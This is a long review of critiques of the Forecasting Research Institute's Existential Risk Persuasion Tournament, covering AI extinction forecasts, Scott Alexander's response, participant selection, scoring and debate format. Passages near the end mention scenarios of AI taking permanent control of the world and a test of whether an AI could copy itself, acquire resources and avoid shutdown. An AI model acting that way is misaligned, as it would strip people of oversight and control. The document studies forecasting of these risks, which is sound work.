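# Rationalist and effective altruist critiques of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

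## The tournament's result and Scott Alexander's response

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting study that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. FRI asked 169 people how likely humanity was to suffer a catastrophe or die out by 2100 from causes such as nuclear war, disease and artificial intelligence, and offered them money to argue with one another about the answers. FRI's chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock. His earlier research had found that a small minority of volunteer forecasters, who became known as superforecasters, consistently predict political and economic events a year or so ahead much better than the rest. The tournament's participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of whom worked on one of the risks in question.

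The tournament's most disputed result is that superforecasters thought AI very unlikely to cause human extinction. Many of the critics are rationalists, a loose community around the website LessWrong that studies how to reason well, or effective altruists, who try to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Both movements have long considered AI one of the main threats to human survival, so a low estimate from forecasters with a proven record was awkward for them. They had to either accept the estimate or explain why they didn't.

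### What the participants did and what they predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, credited both groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future": the experts knew the risks, and the superforecasters had been right before, over short horizons. (The forum page *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* swaps the two headcounts, giving 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.)

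The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. They then discussed their forecasts in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and in the fourth, each team read what another team had written and could revise its forecasts once more. There were 59 questions, and the organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15. They awarded prizes for accurate forecasts on questions that would resolve soon and for arguments that persuaded others. For questions too distant to check, forecasters could earn money by predicting other forecasters' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring.

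Two definitions matter for everything that follows. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant that humans died out or that world population fell below 5,000. The median forecasts for 2100 were:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | about 2.1% | 12% |
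| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI rows use the AI experts' answers. The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Most of that gap comes from disagreement over whether AI will cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure suggests that superforecasters gave such a catastrophe roughly an 18% chance of ending in extinction, and experts 25%, though this is a rough calculation because medians of separate questions need not be consistent with each other. One superforecaster later attributed the low extinction figure to the definition, since an AI would have to find every desert nomad, every Amazon tribe and every billionaire in a bunker to get below 5,000 people, but that obstacle applies to both groups' forecasts.

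In *Forecasting existential risks*, a version of which appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025, Karger et al. (2023) reported "minimal convergence of beliefs" among participants after months of argument and millions of words. They called this lack of convergence the study's most puzzling scientific result. In theory, two ideally rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's current estimates cannot keep disagreeing, because each person's estimate is evidence for the other. The tournament's participants kept disagreeing even though they could see one another's estimates.

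### Alexander looks for a way out

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, writes Astral Codex Ten, one of the blogs rationalists read most. He discussed the result in a July 2023 post, *The Extinction Tournament*. He begins with the hope behind the study, that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce good predictions. He then describes the disappointment: "No amount of discussion could change minds on either side."

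The result also conflicted with Alexander's own views. Alexander (2023) had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, which is eleven times the experts' median and almost ninety times the superforecasters' 0.38%. He also trusted the philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimate of 16% for total extinction risk he compared with the superforecasters' 1%. Unlike the comparison of AI estimates, this one is a little unfair to the superforecasters, because Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which includes disasters that leave survivors but permanently ruin humanity's prospects, over a period running to about 2120.

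Alexander considered several reasons to dismiss the result. One was that the incentives were bad, since forecasters could not collect a prize if humanity went extinct. He thought this objection failed because most of the money rewarded other things, and at such low probabilities hardly anyone would bother to shade an answer for a small gain. Another was that the forecasters were incompetent. He checked this against natural plagues, for which there are centuries of data. The historical rate suggested to him about a 20% chance of a major plague by 2100. Experts said 8% and superforecasters 4%, which seemed reasonable to him given modern medicine. (A participant pointed out that the plague question used a threshold of 1% of humanity killed, well below the usual 10%.) One reader replied that getting this right proves only that the forecasters could use a base rate. It is weak evidence about their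 judgment where no base rate exists, and Alexander himself noticed that the groups disagreed on questions of that kind, namely nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI.

Alexander took more seriously the possibility that participants knew too little about AI to forecast it well. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was worried about AI, had reported this problem on LessWrong. Alexander also asked whether the forecasts were already out of date. The tournament closed before ChatGPT was released, and a leaked figure for the cost of training GPT-4 was already higher than the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024.

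Alexander also estimated how much the superforecasters' answers might have changed since the tournament. Since the summer of 2022, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site with a similar set of questions, had raised their estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe from 30% to 38%, and of one caused by AI from 6% to 15%. If the superforecasters had moved in the same proportion, their estimates would have risen from 9% to about 11% for any catastrophe and from 2.1% to about 5% for one caused by AI. Even on this generous assumption, they would remain far below his own estimate, and the 5% is for catastrophe, a much milder event than extinction. He doubted that they would have moved that far. People had mostly learned since 2022 that AI might come sooner, and most participants already expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work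 people can, before 2100. When FRI went back to a few participants in May 2023, most had not changed their minds.

In a follow-up survey quoted in Alexander's post, FRI asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI arrived by 2070. Their median estimate for extinction from AI rose only from 0.38% to 1%, so their disagreement with Alexander was about more than whether AGI would arrive. He concluded that bad incentives and stupidity did not explain the result: "This is a real, strong disagreement."

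### The question of deference

After ruling out those ways of dismissing the result, Alexander asks a question that has little to do with AI in particular: whether someone may look at the forecasts of such a panel, properly rewarded and carefully averaged, and say "yeah, okay, but I disagree." He allows that ordinary people may sometimes disagree with experts, for instance when the experts do not understand statistics or prediction very well. The tournament seemed to take that excuse away because its panel included people known for predicting well, and Alexander writes that the study "could have been deliberately designed to make me sweat."

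Alexander's answer depends on what it means to update a belief on evidence. On what he calls the inside view theory, "you consult the mysterious lobe of your brain" that deals with such matters, and it produces a new estimate from the tournament's result and everything else you know about AI. If the estimate has hardly moved, the result was not strong evidence for you. This is not irrational on its face, because someone who already knew that most thoughtful outsiders gave low estimates had allowed for much of the disagreement before the tournament.

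Taking the outside view means setting aside how convincing a person finds the arguments and asking how often people are right when their estimates are many times higher than those of a panel chosen for knowledge and accuracy. The post compares such a person to an airline passenger who thinks he should land the plane instead of the pilot. The passenger may feel quite sure, and may have consulted his intuition carefully, but everyone else on board would still want him to sit down. The moon-landing denier poses the same problem, since he has also considered what the experts believe and remained unpersuaded. If the inside view justifies Alexander's disagreement with the experts, it seems to justify the passenger's and the denier's too.

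Alexander considered a compromise: act on the outside view "in order to be a good citizen", but keep reporting one's own estimate. Reporting the undiluted number stops evidence from being counted twice. Suppose ten writers study a question and each privately arrives at 30%, and a panel then says 1%. If all ten defer and publish 5%, a newcomer to the field finds eleven low numbers and assumes that eleven separate judgments roughly agree. In fact there was one low judgment and ten high ones, and the panel's opinion has been counted eleven times. Over several rounds of this, a community can settle on a figure that very few of its members would have reached on their own. The compromise does require readers to know which kind of number they are getting, and most people who state a probability do not specify.

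Alexander eventually moved his estimate towards the tournament's, but not all the way. One reader with experience of prediction contests thought the size of the change about right, and another wanted a much bigger one. Alexander stopped short because of McCluskey's account of the debates. He had been inclined to defer to the panel in the abstract, but he became less inclined when he heard its actual arguments, which struck him as "the same dumb arguments" he was used to dismissing. This reaction is understandable, but people who are wrong have it too, as a moon-landing denier would after talking to an astronomer.

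### What his readers made of the pilot

Objections in the comments weakened the comparison with the pilot. One reader objected that airlines land tens of millions of flights a year and that a pilot who lands badly finds out at once. Another generalized this into a rule that people should defer to those who do something several times a day and can plainly see whether it worked. Nobody who forecasts human extinction has had that kind of feedback.

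The tournament's organisers had made much the same concession before it began. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, described the subject as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes", and called forecasting tournaments misaligned with the goal of producing usable forecasts of it. Waiting would not help much either. If humanity is still here in 2100, the person who said 0.38% will have given that outcome a probability of 99.62%, and the person who said 3% will have given it 97%. The evidence would then favour the first forecast over the second by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1, and over Alexander's 33% by only about 1.5 to 1. Alexander returned to the difficulty the following year, after a group of superforecasters had considered the disputed origin of COVID-19. One hope for forecasting, Alexander (2024) wrote in a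 roundup of news from the field, had been to find people who reason well on questions with clear answers and have them work on less clear ones. Alexander's verdict on whether this had worked was "We can't tell".

The argument that forecasters get no feedback on extinction questions is the best of the replies, but it supports the worried side less than it might seem to. It lowers the weight of the superforecasters' 0.38%, but also of Alexander's 33%, since nobody has tested him on extinctions either. The superforecasters' lack of testing is no reason to think his estimate is more reliable.

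One reader suggested asking how much expertise an expert has, how hard the task is, and what the expert's record looks like. The reader compared forecasters to professional stock-pickers, who know far more about companies than the public does but pick stocks no better than chance. The reader also saw a weakness in the comparison. Any real insight into a stock moves its price until the advantage is gone, and nothing similar happens with forecasts of extinction. The comparison also fits the tournament's experts better than its superforecasters, who earned their title by being accurate. It is unclear whether that accuracy extends to extinction. The only available check is discouraging for both sides, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

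Several readers tried to explain how a worried rationalist differs from a moon-landing denier. One proposed checking whether the experts are really experts, whether their incentives are sound and whether political loyalty is involved. Another argued that people who worry about AI tend to be right about other things, and that AI lacks the data and literature that make nuclear and biological risks easier to judge. But a denier would also think he passes most of these tests, because he believes that NASA has bad incentives and that his friends tend to be right.

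One of the proposed tests is harder to fake. The same reader claimed that experts who discuss AI keep raising their estimates over the years, while experts on the moon landings do not. This would matter if true, because a well-ordered belief should not drift in a predictable direction. Anyone who expects existing arguments to bring them to 10% next year should be at 10% today. The rise on Metaculus fits the claim, but the superforecasters FRI went back to in May 2023 do not, and neither does a software engineer who took part in the tournament, probably as one of the experts. He had put the risk of extinction from AI at 3%. ChatGPT astonished him, but he lowered his estimate to between 2% and 2.5% because language models seemed to him less like agents with dangerous aims of their own than the theory had led him to expect.

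Some readers wanted to drop the question. One argued that if no one can describe a fair way to judge a forecasting contest, people should call the matter unpredictable and decline to give a number. Others deferred to the tournament's forecasts, but this did not always reassure them. One reader who had thought AGI possible but unlikely was startled to see an 87% chance of AGI by 2100 among the experts' forecasts, and reported changing their estimate of serious harm from AI by an order of magnitude, apparently upwards.

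It is unclear whether the large gap between the forecasts matters much in practice. A critic whom Alexander quoted in the 2024 roundup doubted that the superforecasters' low estimates had changed how effective altruists spend their money. Perhaps they should have changed it somewhat. But even a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, not counting future generations. A sceptical forecaster who joined FRI's later study of AI risk wrote that all the sceptics in it thought the danger large enough to justify spending heavily on making AI safe.

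## Who the superforecasters and experts were

### How FRI found them

FRI recruited its superforecasters and its experts by different routes. The superforecasters already had that title, which comes from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a forecasting contest that the US government funded from 2011 to 2015. Each year the project gave the title to roughly the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, and a company that grew out of the project has since added more people. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, said in an interview that the organisers wrote to many superforecasters personally and posted on the forum where superforecasters arrange their next projects (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

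Nobody keeps a list of experts on human extinction, so the organisers wrote to organisations that work on existential risk, university departments, and research laboratories in universities and companies. They also advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and when they disagreed, a third person decided after a group discussion. The 80 people they chose included 32 experts on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate, and 15 "general" experts who studied long-run risks to humanity as a whole. AI experts were the largest group because more of the tournament's questions were about AI than about any other subject.

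In a call on the EA Forum, *Participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, the organisers asked for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and encouraged anyone unsure whether they qualified to apply anyway. They asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000. Alexander also mentioned the tournament on Astral Codex Ten, and at least two people who later criticised it in his comments had applied because he did. Some of the experts whose knowledge he later doubted may therefore have been his readers.

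FRI's invitation was loose, but it could still be selective because it had about six applicants for each expert place. However, it could choose only among people willing to spend months on a forecasting exercise. Karger called the result "a convenience sample" and said FRI did not claim it represented experts in general.

### Whether the AI experts knew enough about AI

McCluskey, the superforecaster whose account of the debates influenced Alexander, "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning". He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. He rated the experts above news pundits and politicians, though perhaps not by much, and was unsure whether the organisers could have found better ones, since they seemed to offer too little money and prestige. The advertised pay supports his point about money. The minimum commitment was 36 to 48 hours,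 so the lowest payment worked out to about $42 to $56 an hour, which would attract a graduate student more than a senior researcher at an AI company.

The software engineer who put the chance of extinction from AI at 3% had worked with machine-learning systems for many years, but he had no forecasting experience and was surprised when FRI accepted him. He could not see why anyone would call him a specialist in long-run risks to humanity, and he suspected he was the kind of expert who had failed to impress McCluskey. He also wrote that the other people he dealt with "clearly belonged there", which is less helpful to the tournament's critics.

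FRI describes the group more favorably. The tournament report lists "well-published AI researchers from top-ranked industrial and academic research labs" among the experts, along with graduate students in synthetic biology and think-tank researchers on existential risk. In a survey, 44% of the experts said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, against 11% of the superforecasters. That is only about four hours a week, and more than half of the experts did not report exceeding it. Hours spent on existential risk also don't measure what McCluskey was looking for, since a think-tank researcher could have spent 2,000 hours on it without ever training a model, while a leading machine-learning researcher could have spent none.

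McCluskey and FRI could both be right. He saw only a small fraction of the 169 participants. If he met ten experts, on average about four would have been AI experts. If eight of the 32 AI experts were first-rate machine-learning researchers, someone who met four of the 32 at random would miss all eight about 30% of the time.

Alexander had a different doubt. He suspected that many participants, perhaps including AI experts who "make robot arms or something", had never met the arguments that AI might cause extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with dozens of other questions, was too little time to absorb them. One expert's experience supports him. This expert persuaded quite a few people to raise their estimates by mentioning considerations they had not thought of and clearing up misreadings of the questions. But another participant recalled that the organisers had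 handed out risk estimates from Ord and from Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist worried about AI, and that the participant's own team had discussed several ways AI could kill everyone, but that the discussion had not changed people's minds. One of Alexander's readers found his suspicion far-fetched because, in the reader's view, the arguments involve no difficult mathematics and a ten-year-old could follow the best-known example.

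Critics who call the experts weak usually assume that better ones would have been more worried, but some participants thought the opposite. One broadly shared McCluskey's complaint but thought the worried camp had only a surface understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with its best critics. Another took part as a superforecaster and had a doctorate in machine learning, so the sceptical group had some technical knowledge too. He argued that Alexander underestimated how hard it is to kill everyone and how slowly societies adopt new technology. If the experts were weak, their 3% deserves less weight, but it could be either too high or too low.

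FRI responded to the criticism by recruiting differently for its 2023 follow-up study of 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. To find worried participants who could argue well, it asked for recommendations from the effective altruism community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two of the tournament's experts, spent a median of 80 hours on the project. The two groups' views barely converged, although Karger thought they understood each other's arguments by the end. This makes it less likely that the superforecasters' figure was low because they didn't know the arguments. The study isn't evidence for or against the experts' 3%, because FRI picked the new group for being worried.

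### Whether the superforecasters were superforecasters

One participant told Alexander that he could ignore the superforecasters because some of them weren't superforecasters. The participant believed that FRI had wrongly counted him as one. He described the discussion as barely above the level of a "normal Internet person" and said that only about a third of his group joined in. He also recalled a man who believed that humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world.

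The participant was probably mistaken about his own status. FRI chose its superforecasters from people who already had the title and assessed everyone else as a possible expert. Someone who had never earned the title would most likely have been among the 80 experts, as the software engineer concluded about himself from the same facts. A clerical error is possible, but the participant's only evidence of one was his own understanding of how FRI had classified him. If he was an expert, his story is a complaint about the quality of the experts. The man who spoke of God could have belonged to either group, because the organisers merged the teams halfway through.

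A strange answer is also weak evidence of incompetence. McCluskey recalled a sceptic who found it very mysterious how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who worked out much of the mathematics of causation, and counted the exchange as his main success in persuading a sceptic. One of Alexander's readers defended the sceptic, writing that Pearl's methods can calculate the effects of an action once somebody supplies a diagram of what causes what, but that in 2023 nobody had a satisfactory way for a machine to learn the diagram from raw data.

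McCluskey's own forecasts might have baffled his teammates. During the tournament he raised his estimate of extinction from causes other than human activity from 0.01% to 2%, twice the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes. He did so mainly because he feared that an alien police force within about ten light years might grow nervous about humanity's ability to settle other star systems. He had reasons, as the man who spoke of God presumably did, but a teammate who reported only the conclusion could have made either of them sound unfit to take part.

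Karger could read every team's discussions, so he saw much more of the tournament than any participant. He told Rodriguez and Harris that some conversations were of "incredibly high quality" and others felt like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. He could not say how many were of each kind, but he had seen good engagement from every group. Karger has an interest in defending his own study, but his criticism of some conversations suggests he wasn't trying to flatter it.

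### Who joined and who left

Sceptics of AI risk complain that the sample included too many effective altruists. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, and such a group would probably give higher estimates than AI researchers at large. Karger accepts that the experts were closer to effective altruism, and perhaps younger, than what people usually mean by experts. He would have liked to start from a defined population, as the organisation AI Impacts does when it surveys authors of computer science papers. That would help readers to see whom the experts represented, but those who took part would still be volunteers. Only 17% of the people AI Impacts approached in 2022 replied, and one EA Forum user suspected that the other 83% were less worried. Karger pointed out that the tournament's experts roughly agreed with earlier surveys,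 but this is only mildly reassuring because those surveys may lean the same way for the same reason.

In an EA Forum discussion of Tetlock and AI risk, one user made a harsher version of this complaint, writing that people who work on AI safety have a "giant financial and status incentive" to exaggerate the danger, and that people who overestimate it are more likely to enter the field. A user familiar with the research objected that the tournament had recruited experts on AI and not safety workers, but later became less sure of this. Another found the talk of giant incentives odd, because anyone who wanted to be rich and famous could find many better careers. The critic answered that a safety researcher's job and standing still depend on the risk being high. A third user pointed out that AI developers profit from playing down the danger, and that the same accusation would apply equally well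 to people who work on nuclear war or climate change.

Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. A wish to promote their own field would explain the higher estimate, but so would real knowledge of the danger. That motive doesn't fit the climate experts FRI interviewed before the tournament, who gave climate change such a low chance of causing extinction that FRI dropped the question. It also would not explain why participants who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others. A gloomy view of the world in general would explain that, and so would a correct belief that the world is fragile.

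The point about who enters the field is harder to answer, but it applies to both groups. One user said that forecasters who took AI risk seriously might already have left forecasting to work on it. Karger thought the most worried experts might have skipped the tournament to spend the time reducing the risk. He also recalled three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the dangers weren't real. If their absence had any effect, it would have made the superforecasters' median slightly too high.

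About 51% of the experts dropped out after the tournament began, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One EA Forum user argued that superforecasters are used to spending their evenings on forecasting contests but that this is unusual for a professor, so the experts who joined and stayed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity. The user proposed inviting academics with no connection to existential risk to see whether those who accepted were also more worried than average. One participant who stayed to the end gave more ordinary reasons: they had promised to finish, believed in forecasting, and wanted the money.

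The dropouts probably had little effect on the headline figures. If 51% of the experts left, about 39 remained, but 71 had answered the compulsory question about extinction from AI, so at least 32 of those answers came from people who later left. Karger was not too worried about the final medians either, because those who stayed had hardly changed their minds. But he thought the dropouts were a big problem for measuring how much the debates had changed people's views.

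### How far the medians could move

How much critics could change the median by disqualifying people depends on how many they removed and which side of the middle those people were on. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% comes from 88 answers. Removing five impostors who had all given tiny estimates would move it up two and a half places in the ranking, and adding similarly low estimates from the three who declined would move it down one and a half. To raise it to the experts' 3%, critics would have to disqualify two thirds of the superforecasters who answered below 3%, even if a quarter of the group had answered 3% or higher.

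The AI experts' median is much easier to shift, because only 27 AI experts answered the question. Suppose that 42% of them, or about 11, had attended an effective altruism meetup, and that all 11 were in the upper part of the ranking. Without them, the median would fall from the fourteenth-lowest forecast to between the eighth and the ninth. This is an extreme case, and some of the 11 may have gone to a single meetup and come away unconvinced. Still, the make-up of the sample could explain a fair part of the experts' 3%, while nothing known about how the superforecasters were recruited could explain much of their 0.38%. Removing experts for knowing too little could move the 3% either way. Removing the software engineer would leave it almost unchanged, since his forecast was the median.

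The participants' accounts cannot replace the missing numbers. About a dozen participants, some 7% of the total, described the tournament in the comments on Alexander's blog. They were readers of the blog, and Alexander had just told them he was looking for reasons to doubt the result. Most had seen only one or two teams. Hardly any reported what the people they found unimpressive had forecast, so nobody can tell whether excluding those people would raise or lower a median.

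## How participants were questioned, scored and made to debate

Other critics objected more to what FRI asked participants to do than to whom it chose. They thought the extinction question missed the outcome they feared most, and that the scoring rewarded people for agreeing with one another. Participants on both sides of the argument about AI also complained that the debates were too long and covered too many subjects to change anyone's mind.

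### The threshold of 5,000 survivors

Suppose AI systems took permanent control of the world and kept several billion people alive but gave them no say over their future. Most people who worry about AI would call that an existential catastrophe. It would count as survival on the tournament's extinction question, because more than 5,000 people would be left. It would count as a catastrophe in the tournament only if a tenth of humanity died within five years.

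The threshold clearly affected how participants reasoned. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that tribes without outside contact have about ten thousand members, twice the threshold. Another argued that an AI at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than people have to exterminate raccoons. The superforecaster who blamed the definition for the low extinction figure wrote that it left "simply no room for higher numbers", but personally estimated about 3%, the same as the experts' median. Since someone who took the threshold that seriously still arrived at 3%, the many superforecasters who said 0.38% or less must have had other reasons too.

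Readers on the EA Forum wanted to know what participants would have said about a permanent loss of human control. One supposed that the answer would fall between the extinction and catastrophe figures (0.38% and 2.1% for superforecasters). It could be higher than both, since people could lose control without anybody dying. Another reader asked for separate forecasts of world takeover by dictators, a lasting dystopia and loss of control. This reader thought the date humans lost control mattered more than the date of any disaster that followed, because nobody could predict what would happen in between.

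Someone answering for FRI guessed that the organisers chose extinction and catastrophe because they were easier to define. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, who make the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that his team had spent about six months on definitions. Earlier writers had used "risk from AI" for everything from annoyance to extinction, so nobody could compare their numbers. Counting survivors avoids that problem, but it is much harder to date the point at which humans stopped being in charge.

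The tournament asked when AGI would arrive. The answer depended on when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed or, if he said nothing clear, on what a panel of experts thought he would say. One of Alexander's readers found this deeply problematic. McCluskey thought it was close to a good question, but he wondered how it would be settled if an AI catastrophe killed the panel.

A participant who dropped out had the opposite complaint about the questions. Answering about sixty questions on how disaster might strike "felt a bit like a push poll", a survey written to steer people towards an opinion. If this affected anyone's answers, it probably raised their estimates of the risk.

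Because of the threshold, the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate doesn't cover everything that could go permanently wrong with AI. The threshold does much less to explain why they disagreed with the experts, because the two groups' estimates for catastrophe also differed widely, and the survival of a few remote tribes wouldn't affect whether an event counted as a catastrophe.

### What FRI paid people to predict

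The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held back part of its grant to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to people who made accurate forecasts on questions that would resolve by 2030. It has since analysed 38 of those questions. FRI used a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

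A participant might believe that an event has a 20% chance of happening but expect the group's median forecast to be 2%. If the participant forecasts 20%, their expected Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.16. If they forecast 2%, it is 0.2 × 0.98² + 0.8 × 0.02², or about 0.19. Lower Brier scores are better, so the participant gets a better expected score by reporting their own belief than by matching the group.

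This doesn't work for a question about 2100, because few people will think harder now for a small payment then. FRI used reciprocal scoring for such questions, but accounts differ on how it worked. McCluskey wrote that FRI scored each forecast by how close it came to the median of other participants, excluding those the forecaster had interacted with. He worried that this encouraged groupthink and discouraged people from using evidence that was hard to put into words. Under the rule he described, the participant in the example would expect to score better by saying 2%, because an honest 20% would be 18 points away from the expected median.

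Karger described a different rule, under which participants first gave their own forecast on each long-run question, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. FRI scored only these predictions and offered no reward for the personal forecasts. A participant could therefore honestly give 20% as a personal forecast and predict 2% for the group without losing any reward. The published medians of 0.38% and 3% come from the personal forecasts.

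The results support Karger's version. If FRI had scored people's own forecasts by how close they were to the median, the top scorers' forecasts should have been close to it. But among the fifth of superforecasters with the highest reciprocal scores, the median forecast for extinction from AI was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. McCluskey's mistake is understandable, since FRI itself has described the long-run forecasts as "incentivized".

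Even if McCluskey had been right about the rule, it would not necessarily have lowered the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. A forecaster who believed 20% but reported 2% would still have been above the median and so would not have changed it. One who believed 0.01% but expected others to say 2% would have had a reason to report a higher number, which would have raised the median.

Karger's account answers the charge of groupthink but raises a problem with incentives. FRI's researchers had earlier divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups and asked them questions that would soon have answers. The first group had no incentive to be accurate, the second earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The second and third groups did about equally well, and both did better than the first. The tournament's headline figures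 come from questions like the first group's, with no reward for accuracy. Prizes for good arguments and the wish to look sensible in front of teammates may have made up for some of this. McCluskey thought of a more unusual incentive. If the tournament were rescored in 2050 and he came out near the top, his record might be valuable enough for someone to revive him from cryonic suspension.

### What a high reciprocal score shows

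In both groups, the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. The AI experts' median for a catastrophe caused by AI fell from 12% to 3% when FRI counted only the top-scoring fifth. The exact figure means little, because a fifth of the 27 AI experts who answered the extinction question is only five or six people, but the pattern also held among the superforecasters.

FRI had some evidence that people with better reciprocal scores are more accurate on short-run questions, but none for questions about the distant future, so the scores don't establish that better forecasters worry less. FRI also warned that superforecasters had beaten experts at predicting other people's forecasts only because they were better at predicting those of other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community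 whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may simply have known what the others would say.

That warning does not explain why the top-scoring experts were less worried than other experts. A likely reason, given in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), is that participants who thought the danger from AI was great also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. People often assume that others see things roughly as they do. A participant who believed 20% and guessed that the superforecasters would say 10% would have scored terribly, even if 20% was the right answer about AI. The top scorers' low estimates are therefore weak evidence that the risk is low, though they do suggest that some worried participants didn't realise how unusual their views were.

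### Three months of discussion threads

The organisers wanted arguments as well as numbers. The call for participants, *Participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, asked teams to write explanations that would persuade others to change their views in the right direction. Nobody could check which direction was right for a question about 2100, so participants voted on which of their teammates' comments had been most useful, and FRI paid cash prizes to the winners. McCluskey gave little attention to these prizes.

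He thought the first round of persuasion was fairly productive, but that there was little left to learn after a couple of weeks. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. Teams spent much of the later part writing summaries of their views and reading other teams' summaries, which rarely contained anything important that his own team had missed. With 59 questions to cover, participants had little time for those he thought most important, such as when AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. On the website, people had to search many pages for new comments, and if they entered a forecast in the wrong order, their teammates often couldn't see it.

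Other participants had similar trouble. One estimated that only about a fifth of their group kept talking after the first round, and that many questions got answers from just two or three people. The software engineer who forecast 3% spent hours on research at the start, then began to procrastinate, and thought that putting everyone in a conference room for a weekend would have worked far better than the debate. Another participant had never changed their own mind or anyone else's in a comment thread where people reply hours or days apart, and kept wanting to set up calls. Yet another recalled that by the time superforecasters and experts met, everyone had been participating for months and nobody had to post anything.

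As a result, some forecasts were very careless. A participant who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22% saw people give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and saw someone predict that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. Such answers would badly distort a mean but affect a median much less, because an absurd answer counts no more than any other on the same side of the middle.

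Some participants thought well of the debates. One told a disappointed dropout that most of the best discussions had come late in the tournament, by which time McCluskey thought people had stopped learning. Another praised several teammates for detailed and well-supported reasoning. People on both sides also criticised the format. The sceptic who thought the worried camp had only a surface knowledge of machine learning agreed that the tournament was poorly suited to detailed argument. He thought this did little harm where people differed only in degree, but a lot where they disagreed about fundamentals, as they did about AI. FRI restricted discussion of dangerous biological information, so one biology expert couldn't fully explain to the superforecasters why engineered diseases worried him.

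Superforecasters also outnumbered experts, with 88 answering the question about extinction from AI, compared with 27 AI experts and 44 other experts. McCluskey suspected that this imbalance put mild peer pressure on the AI experts. On an optional question about the computing power used in the largest AI experiment, 33 superforecasters but only two AI experts answered.

Peer pressure might partly explain why the AI experts lowered their estimate. Before any discussion, their median probability of extinction was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The experts had moved towards the larger group, though Karger thought good arguments or the news that summer might also explain the change. But the superforecasters had privately settled on 0.5% before peer pressure or boredom could affect them, and critics would have found that figure almost as hard to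 accept as 0.38%.

Karger agreed with many of the complaints. He told Rodriguez and Harris that he would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure, and that persuasion had been "largely a wash". He recalled that experts cited Ord's book, superforecasters replied that Ord was just one philosopher, and neither side got any further. He gave less weight to the complaint that participants had not engaged enough, because critics can say that about any study. He thought experts and superforecasters had put more work into the tournament than into any earlier study of these risks, and he wanted evidence that more hours would have changed the results.

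### Whether a better debate would have brought agreement

FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with its follow-up study of 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics. The method, known as adversarial collaboration, has people who disagree work together to find out why. This time participants had eight weeks and a single subject. They read background material, made forecasts and argued online, and also held structured video calls, some with outside experts. The median worried participant spent 31 hours on the project, and the median sceptic spent 80.

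FRI asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk by 2100. For each crux, they estimated how likely the event was and what they would believe about the risk if it happened. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to about 1%. But they gave it about a 1% chance, so on average they expected the answer to move their estimate by less than 0.02 percentage points.

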